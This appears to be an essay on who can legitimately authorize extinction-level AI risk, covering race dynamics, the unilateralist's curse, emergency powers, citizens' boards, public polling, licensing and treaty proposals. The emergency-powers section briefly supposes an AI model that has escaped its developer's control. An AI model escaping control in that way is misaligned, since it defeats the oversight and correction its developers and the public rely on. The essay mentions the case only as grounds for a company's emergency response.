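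A person who debated the question with Häggström online would accept a 1 per cent risk of extinction for AI's potential benefits, and would seriously consider 20 per cent. Häggström doubted that most people would agree and said that somebody should at least ask them. A Faust parameter, like a taste for mountaineering, may show which risks a person would happily take with her own life, but it doesn't give her the right to impose them on others.

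### Two per cent, thirty-five times

Häggström's warning about repeated releases applies across companies too. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, so the industry could reach the 35th release quickly. Smaller risks take longer to add up, if each release's risk is independent of the others:

| Risk of extinction per release | Releases until survival is less likely than not |
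|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 35 |
| 1 per cent | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 |

The risks may well not be independent. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that every model of a certain kind is deadly, and otherwise none is. The first release would then carry the whole risk, and if people survived it, the other 34 would add nothing. But new models are usually more capable than old ones, so surviving one release is only weak evidence that the next is safe. The true total probably lies between 2 per cent and what it would be if the risks were independent.

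Aaronson's 2 per cent applied to a single bargain, so it would make sense to treat it as a limit on the combined risk of all releases. Spread evenly over 35 independent releases, it allows a risk of about 1 in 1,700 for each. No company can claim the full 2 per cent for itself, and nobody is responsible for dividing it up.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Counting expected deaths is a natural way to weigh such risks, but philosophers disagree about whether this works when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, but he doesn't treat that figure as decisive.

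His hesitation comes from a problem that dates to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. In Nick Bostrom's modern version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small Pascal thinks the chance is, the mugger can promise a larger reward until the reward multiplied by its chance is worth more than the wallet, and by that calculation Pascal should hand it over.

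Ignoring very small probabilities is the obvious remedy, but it also has a drawback. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any consistent rule will sometimes require a strange choice, either giving up a certain and excellent outcome for a minuscule chance of a far better one, or passing up an enormous gain to avoid a minuscule extra risk. A rule can avoid both only by allowing circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

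Bostrom estimates that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. If their lives count too, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 10 billion expected deaths, and a critic could use that figure to justify forbidding almost anything. But a developer could equally argue that a new model would save 10 billion expected lives if it reduced the chance of extinction from other causes by one in a million. Both arguments use the same number, so the answer depends on whether the model raises or lowers the total probability of extinction, which people already disagreed about.

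The dispute matters less for AI than it did for colliders. A developer who puts the risk at 2 per cent, about the chance of being dealt three of a kind in five-card poker, can't dismiss it as a philosophical puzzle, because taking a chance of that size seriously doesn't require an unusual theory.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Saunders describes racing as doing something that would otherwise be wrong, because it improves your chance of beating someone who would be worse. This is a good reason only if the rival exists, is trying to win, is close to succeeding, and is enough worse than you to matter. Joining the race must also not make the rival move faster or take less care.

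People often forget the last condition. Suppose a company believes that a careless rival, left alone, would bring a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the risk would be 10 per cent if the company led instead. If joining the race gives it an even chance of leading, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But suppose the competition makes both of them hurry, so that the figures rise to 28 and 14 per cent:

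(28 + 14) ÷ 2 = 21 per cent

By joining, the company has made the world slightly more dangerous, even though it is still twice as safe as its rival.

The case for the Manhattan Project was strong at first. In 1942 the Nazis were about as bad as a rival could be, and the Allies had good reason to think German physicists were working on a bomb. Arthur Compton's later remark about preferring Nazi slavery to the end of mankind shows that even then he saw a limit to what the race could justify. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project once he learned this. Almost everyone else stayed, and the Trinity test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Albert Einstein, who had helped warn President Roosevelt about a German bomb, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans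 would fail.

By then the project had other aims, such as ending the war with Japan, and most of the physicists no longer feared that the air might ignite. So they weren't knowingly risking a global catastrophe to beat a rival that had already lost. But the original reason for the project had gone, and nobody had to seek new permission to continue. The project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and they tested a close copy in 1949.

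Saunders concludes that anyone who joins a race should write down in advance what would make them stop, and keep checking whether the rival is really close. Anthropic has set one such condition by promising to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead. But it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies.

### What the AI companies say about each other

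AI companies certainly have close rivals, but it is less clear that those rivals are worse. Häggström recounts how people founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, then founded Anthropic and xAI because they distrusted OpenAI. Each founder may have been sincere, and some may have been right. But reasoning meant to put the technology in safer hands led to four competitors where there had been one, so it is hard to believe that joining the race didn't speed it up.

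In February 2026, Anthropic cited competition as a reason for giving up its promise to pause development. Its policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

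GovAI describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced very costly safeguards or even a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had an incentive not to do so. That is a fair criticism of a promise that a company makes to itself and enforces itself. It would also be a reason to let someone else decide when a model has crossed the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that the company had let people believe it was more tightly bound than that.

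By the summer of 2026, people throughout the AI industry were saying that competition made it hard for any one company to slow down alone. On 28 July, staff at the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in full, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Clark, in *Import AI 467*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing on whatever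 the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back.

If that description is accurate, it explains why no company stops. Häggström replies that an explanation isn't automatically an excuse, and compares the companies to a player who always chooses to betray the others. The signatories might answer that they are trying to change the conditions they compete under, which is to their credit. But by asking the government for help, they acknowledge that competition determines how fast they move. Since nobody chose that pace, it is hard to defend as anyone's considered judgement about what risk is worth taking.

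Rivalry hasn't prevented all restraint. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, after Hugging Face was hacked and early signs suggested that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company said new safeguards were guiding how fast it developed models. It accepted a computing overhead of about 20 per cent for extra monitoring, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic delayed training its next model that autumn. These delays were modest, and a company might lose its position if it delayed longer. But a company that can wait six weeks can't claim that competition leaves it no choice.

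### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that marginal risk, the danger a model adds to a chosen baseline, is often a sensible measure. If the baseline is a world without AI, or one with only the models of 2023, the comparison shows how much more harm somebody could do with the new model. The measure becomes a problem when the baseline is the models competitors now sell. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all take this comparison into account, according to their safety frameworks. If one of them releases a model with weak safeguards, the others may weaken their own.

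Suppose ten companies sell similar models, which together create a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one company withdrew its model, nearly everyone who wanted to misuse it would switch to another, so the total risk would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Each company can therefore truthfully say that it adds just 0.1 points. But those ten figures add up to only 1 point, so no company counts the other 4.

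The baseline also moves. If each new model is only a tenth more dangerous than the best one already on sale, every release looks like a small step. After twenty such steps, with companies taking turns to cite each other, the newest model is nearly seven times as dangerous as the one they started from:

1.1<sup>20</sup> ≈ 6.7

Derek Parfit discussed a similar puzzle in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so each can say that he would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. Similarly, the people exposed to the risk never authorized the competitor's model, so its presence on the market doesn't give anyone permission to release another.

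Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to limit the damage. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its policy requires it to admit when the total risk is high, compare its safeguards with its rivals', and report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows weaker requirements only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If OpenAI counted how its decision would affect its competitors' decisions, that condition would stop companies from weakening their safeguards in response to one another. But OpenAI makes that assessment itself, and it began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

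### Emergency powers

Governments sometimes act before getting permission, and the law allows this within limits. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state can suspend some rights, but not the right to life, when an emergency threatens the life of the nation. It has to proclaim the emergency publicly, do no more than the situation strictly requires, and tell the other parties to the treaty what it has suspended and why. In Britain, emergency regulations under a 2004 law lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. Courts can also intervene. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he returned them.

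Governments abuse emergency powers, and emergencies can last for decades. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year since. But a president has to renew it publicly, and a legislature or court can object. An AI company that uses a race with rivals to justify taking risks has no such limits. The emergency it claims has no end date, no court will decide afterwards whether the danger was real, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them.

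The law also allows private people to act without permission in some emergencies. During a storm in 1905, the crew of a steamship at Duluth, Minnesota, kept the ship tied to a dock they no longer had permission to use, and the waves threw the ship against it. The state's supreme court later found that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the ship's owners pay for the damage. They could use another man's dock without his permission because the danger was sudden, they hadn't caused the storm, and money could repair the harm. But AI companies helped create the race they complain about and have had years to ask for permission, and no payment could make up for a global catastrophe.

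A company can still claim a narrower authority to act without permission in an emergency. If it finds that one of its models has escaped, or that someone is using a model to attack hospitals, it should stop the harm at once and explain itself afterwards. Like the asteroid launch, this response is brief and reduces a danger that already exists.

Saunders's rule for everything else is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority circumstances allow, and at least to involve people who have no stake in the decision. He accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but wants evidence of a specific threat rather than a general fear that enemies might be listening. Companies plan a new frontier model months before they finish training it, so they have plenty of time to seek permission.

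## What governments and the public can authorize

An AI company can seek permission only if somebody is entitled to give it. Most proposals would give the decision to a government, an international body or a panel of ordinary citizens. People usually defend this on grounds of fairness, but there is also a statistical argument that when several people can each start something dangerous on their own, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

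### One optimist among ten

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, cooling the whole world. All twenty may be honest and public-spirited, but every estimate contains some error, and one overly favourable estimate is enough to start the project.

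Suppose an experiment is in fact too dangerous to run. Ten laboratories could each run it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40

Suppose ten laboratories can each decide alone whether to run a dangerous experiment, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to proceed. The chance that at least one proceeds is about 40 per cent. With fifty laboratories it would be 92 per cent. If the ten had to vote, and needed six votes to proceed, the chance of wrongly proceeding would fall to about 3 in a million, because at least six would have to make the same mistake.

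Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859, reportedly because a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project. In 1939 he realized that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He told nobody until war broke out, then confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Other physicists may have kept the same idea secret, but only one had to share it for the project to begin.

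As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could start or block a project alone should become less willing to do so. They should first share their evidence. If they still disagree, or can't talk to each other, each can ask how good the project would look if everyone else had decided against it. In one of their models, someone who shares the decision with three others should act only if the project looks better than neutral by at least the size of a typical error.

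### When the curse is weaker

The 40 per cent figure assumes that the laboratories make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed study, the chance of a mistake is 5 per cent whether any one of them can act alone or six must agree. AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers, so their errors are probably linked. That weakens the curse, but it also removes much of the benefit of a vote among AI companies, because voting helps most when the voters have different evidence.

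*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every group, because members can also correct for it themselves. This works only if the optimists remember to make the correction, and those with money at stake have a reason not to.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions usually limit the damage. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if software warns of side effects, because years of trials will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such later checks, as with tail risks, badly regulated industries and new technologies, and he thinks future AI falls into all three categories.

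The model also assumes that a project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out. AI companies reject this assumption about their own race, since each hopes to be safer than its rivals. Some may be right, but a company's estimate of how safe it is compared with its rivals is likely to be too favourable.

The same arithmetic counts against giving everyone a veto. If ten governments can each block a good project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will block it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This defence is good for ordinary inventions, which people can usually abandon if they turn out badly. It is weaker for projects that risk extinction, because history can't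 include a case in which one person's mistake killed everyone.

A government can usually approve a wrongly blocked experiment later, but nobody can reverse a global catastrophe. This is a reason to accept more mistaken refusals when the possible harm is global, though a refusal also does harm if the project would have saved lives. The unilateralist's curse is an argument about avoiding mistakes, so it doesn't show who has the right to decide. Ten laboratory directors could greatly reduce the chance of error by voting among themselves, but everyone else at risk would still have no say.

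### When the president has to approve

The United States has had a rule since the 1960s for large-scale experiments that might harm the environment. In July 1962 an American nuclear test high above the Pacific, Starfish Prime, damaged several satellites and put out street lights in Hawaii. Astronomers were also protesting against a military plan to put millions of tiny copper needles into orbit. On 17 April 1963 President Kennedy issued NSAM 235, a confidential order titled *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects* (White House, 1963).

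Under the order, an agency had to tell the president's science adviser about any large experiment that might have significant or lasting effects on the environment, early enough for him to change or cancel it. The agency also had to explain why the experiment mattered and what harm it might do. The adviser could commission an independent study before making a recommendation. Any experiment that might do significant or lasting harm needed the president's approval.

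Kennedy also included any experiment that might lead people at home or abroad to allege such effects, even if the agency was sure they were wrong. A collider that people feared might destroy the Earth would easily have qualified. But the order gave those people no part in the decision. Officials were to inform the public after approval, as far as national security allowed. Under the order, international bodies "may be consulted" about effects beyond the United States, but the American government kept the final decision.

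President Carter's directive PD/NSC-25 replaced the order in December 1977. It requires the president's approval for experiments that might have "particularly serious or protracted adverse effects", and the agency head's approval if the effects would be only "serious or protracted". Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy* that the directive doesn't explain the difference.

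They also looked at how officials had used the two directives to protect the Earth from organisms brought back from space. Kennedy's order had been applied to such a mission, presumably Apollo, because no country has since brought back material from a place where it thought life was possible. If so, White House oversight didn't stop the astronauts from opening the hatch in the Pacific. By 2019 nobody had applied Carter's directive to a sample-return mission, because NASA had judged that its missions to comets and asteroids posed no major threat.

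Carter's directive has mattered more for launching nuclear material into space. Approval for these launches took four to nine years. Locke and colleagues report that requiring a presidential signature encouraged agencies to analyse too much, while the White House's review could be a formality. A president's signature shows who is responsible for a decision, but it doesn't prove that the president weighed the risk.

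In August 2019 President Trump replaced the directive's section on nuclear launches with *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, which sets risk limits in advance. For example, the chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public to more than 25 rem, about 40 times an average American's yearly dose, should be no higher than 1 in 100,000. If that chance is 1 in a million or more, a government launch needs approval from the president or, in most cases, the White House science director. These rules set both how much risk is acceptable and who decides. The rest of the original directive, which covers dangers to the whole planet, still has no numerical limits.

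Locke and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed on bringing rocks back from Mars covered how to return the samples safely, but not whether to return them at all. One European study did not consider a stricter approach because it "would simply lead to the cancellation of the MSR [Mars sample return] mission". Locke and colleagues also observe that the proposed limit on the chance of releasing a Martian particle, 1 in a million, isn't necessarily adequate just because people often use it.

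The directives also apply only to federal agencies. A company that trains an AI model with its own money needs no presidential approval under either.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes from one organism into another. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called public hearings, and in July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt the riskier experiments for three months. It later extended the pause.

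The city manager appointed a board of eight residents to advise the city. Its chair was a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, and the other members included a nun, a doctor, a structural engineer and a university teacher who studied science policy. None of the members did recombinant DNA research. They met regularly through the autumn, visited laboratories and questioned scientists on both sides. They also held a mock trial in which supporters and opponents of the research cross-examined each other, with the residents as the jury.

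In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under federal safety rules, with extra precautions such as more testing of the bacteria, health monitoring of laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the work. In February the council made most of these recommendations law and banned experiments in the highest risk category. The city's law applied to everyone who did such work in Cambridge, including companies, while the federal rules covered only laboratories that took federal money.

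The board is good evidence that people without scientific training can understand a technical dispute if they have enough time and hear from both sides. It also shows that ordinary people sometimes say yes when asked. The pause lasted about seven months, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

But the city manager chose the members, so they were not a random sample of residents. They also considered the safety of particular laboratories rather than whether anyone should alter genes at all. And if a dangerous bacterium had escaped, it could have spread across the river to Boston, whose residents had no vote in Cambridge.

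### A say for everyone affected

Those neighbours' complaint rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Robert Dahl defended a version of it in 1970. The usual objection is that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it is made. If a town votes on whether to build a chemical plant or a park, the people downwind are affected only if the plant wins. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle should therefore include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome, which in practice could give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

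Giving everyone in the world a say would be strange for a chemical plant, but it is right for a risk of human extinction, because everyone is exposed. However, no institution represents everyone. The winner of the 2024 American presidential election received about 77 million votes, from fewer than 1 in 100 of the world's people. Even a unanimous American electorate could not accept a risk on behalf of people in Nigeria or Indonesia.

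Public attitudes to AI also differ between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China but 39 per cent in the United States agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The question concerned consumer products rather than catastrophic risk, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach richer, better-educated people. Still, a gap that wide is a good reason not to treat the views of one country's public as a substitute for another's.

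A vote among governments would include more people, but about seven in ten people live under governments that V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, classes as autocracies. An unelected minister can sign a treaty without any mandate from the people it is meant to protect.

Future generations are even harder to include in the decision. Parliaments make laws for people who are too young to vote or not yet born, which is easier to defend because those people can later repeal the laws. They couldn't undo an extinction, so a majority alive today has a much stronger claim to take a risk whose results later voters could reverse than a risk of permanent harm.

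### The case for democratizing risk

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study threats to humanity, criticize their own field. They argue that a small and unusual group has decided what counts as a catastrophe. Its most influential members tend to believe that humans should use technology to become something better, that morality means maximizing total well-being, and that the distant future matters most. Under one influential definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as extinction does.

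Few people hold all these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, a family of theories that judge acts by their results. They cite another survey, of an association of people who want to enhance humans with technology, in which 90 per cent of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp admit that a rare belief may still be true, but they think it is risky to let one uncommon view determine which dangers count and which emergency measures those dangers justify. They want experts to find out what the public values, use methods such as citizens' assemblies, and keep the study of how extinction might happen separate from the debate about how bad it would be.

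This criticism applies to people who warn about AI as well as to people who build it. If its founders' curiosity does not entitle a company to accept a 2 per cent risk on everyone's behalf, a theory of the far future does not entitle a few researchers to commit everyone to a permanent halt. But the two cases are not quite equal, because people can end a halt that proves mistaken.

### A crime of endangering humanity

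A public vote might also approve something terrible. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a limit on what anyone can authorize. In *Endangering Humanity*, she argues for a new international crime called postericide, which a person would commit by intentional or reckless conduct capable of bringing about the near extinction of humanity. They could be prosecuted before any extinction happened, for creating or worsening a process that could kill everyone if it continued.

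In one of her examples, an elected American president withdraws from the Paris climate agreement and helps cause extreme warming. In another, a large fossil fuel company sells the world a way to reflect sunlight, then collapses in a financial crash, causing termination shock. She doesn't claim that either example would certainly meet the definition, but they show that under her proposal, neither an election victory nor a contract with governments would excuse the person responsible.

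Following the philosopher Henry Shue, McKinnon argues that a danger deserves action, even without an exact probability, if the possible loss is massive, prevention isn't excessively expensive, and people understand how the harm would happen and can see the conditions for it building up. Climate change fits the last condition well, but AI, which she places among the dangers with much less evidence and reliable theory, fits it less well. A defendant could argue that experts still disagree about whether a model could cause extinction.

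The proposal also needs a court, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined the International Criminal Court, and the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Even a law that states could enforce only occasionally might make directors and ministers more careful. But it might also make them hide evidence of danger, since proof that they knew about a risk would help convict them.

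### Ignorance, delay and capture

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks many voters know too little to make good decisions, and would restrict their power. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses Brennan's view alongside that of the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that a diverse group reasoning together can do better than individual experts. Brennan's concern is a serious objection to a snap referendum on strangelets. But citizens can leave the risk estimate to experts and decide only how much risk to accept, as the residents of Cambridge did after hearing evidence for months.

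A better objection is that authorization could take too long. Anthropic releases new models every few months, and a process as slow as a nuclear launch approval would finish after people had stopped using the model under review. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes three stages so that people have some say even if time is short. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft statement within months. People would then debate the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly, which could change or replace the draft.

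She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, partly because chatbot users don't represent the world and the models have their own biases. She compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. The comparison is fair for rules about chatbot behavior, which people can amend, but it wouldn't justify using the first draft to approve an irreversible risk.

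Capture is the danger that the company being judged controls the process. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, explain that a company can choose which questions to ask, leave out those that threaten its business, and decide afterwards which answers are feasible. Participants may sincerely agree about a minor matter, and the company can then present their agreement as public support. Cohen and Suzor therefore want people outside the process to be able to challenge it, which would require ways to organize, independent information, and a separation of powers so that the company does not judge its own decisions.

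### What people have said about superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the ban to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that such AI can be developed safely and controllably. By 2026 more than 133,000 people had signed, according to Rost, and Britain's House of Lords had debated a moratorium.

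Requiring both conditions keeps expert findings separate from public permission. But the statement doesn't define strong buy-in, which could be shown by a poll, a referendum or a decision by parliaments. Support of 60 per cent in one country is also very different from 60 per cent everywhere.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only about 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. But the 64 per cent combines people who would allow superhuman AI under strict conditions with people who never would. The word "proven" also makes the cautious answer attractive, because few people want unsafe AI.

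In a 2025 Gallup survey that made the tradeoff more explicit, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while about 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. This is stronger evidence of caution, though the question combined AI safety with the more familiar worry about personal data.

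Neither question covered what probability of catastrophe people would accept, or what they would want in return. The answers make it hard for a company to claim that the public supports a race to superintelligence. But even if the percentages were reversed, they would be a poor basis for approving such a race, because most respondents would have thought about the matter for less than a minute.

### Consultations run by AI companies

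AI companies have asked the public about some of their decisions. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and later held smaller forums on AI chatbots. OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

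These exercises show that large international consultations are possible, but they covered how products should behave or what people wanted from them, not whether a company may expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's 81,000 interviewees were all its own customers and made up about one in 100,000 people worldwide.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for judging how much power such a process really has. Applied to the release of a new model, it would look like this:

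| Level | What the public process does | Who decides on the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company asks for it | The company |
| 2 | Makes a specific decision | The public process, unless the company overrules it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The public process |
| 4 | Makes a binding decision whenever a model meets a condition set in advance | The public process |
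| 5 | Also controls when and how such decisions are made | A system of public bodies that check each other |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment belongs at level 1. The company used the public's principles to train a research model, and later used one of those principles in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the scale too quickly, because a binding decision by badly informed or unrepresentative people could be worse than advice. But below level 3, a company can still impose a risk on everyone after the public has refused it.

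Governments, like companies, can overrule the citizens' groups they consult. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, a group of 150 people chosen by lot, made 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament later weakened many others. An elected government has a better claim than a company to overrule such a group, because voters can remove the government.

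### Licences and international approval

A licensing requirement would let someone outside the company block a release beforehand rather than punish the company afterwards. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke those licences. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. Congress has not passed the bill, and the White House Accord of 2026 relies on voluntary commitments.

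Licensing would remove the company's power to judge its own case, which would be a large improvement on current practice. But it could also help big companies, which can afford the paperwork and might persuade the agency to write rules that keep out smaller rivals. Licensing would have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

An American licence would still come from a government that most people at risk can't vote for. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world might eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful AI projects. But that agency has limited authority. It checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it doesn't decide whether they may build a reactor. If it finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.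 North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, proposed a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in banning the largest AI training runs and tracking advanced chips. This would stop companies and countries from going ahead alone, which is the problem the unilateralist's curse describes. It would also give two governments most of the power to decide when the ban should end.

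An international body could share that power more widely, but much would depend on its voting rule. If about 190 countries each had a veto and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly using it, even a safe and valuable project would almost certainly fail. A simple majority would let governments accept a risk over the objections of nearly half the world. A higher threshold, such as approval by three-quarters of countries, together containing three-quarters of the world's people, would make a mistaken approval unlikely without letting one government block a project alone. It would still expose up to a quarter of humanity to a risk their own governments had refused.
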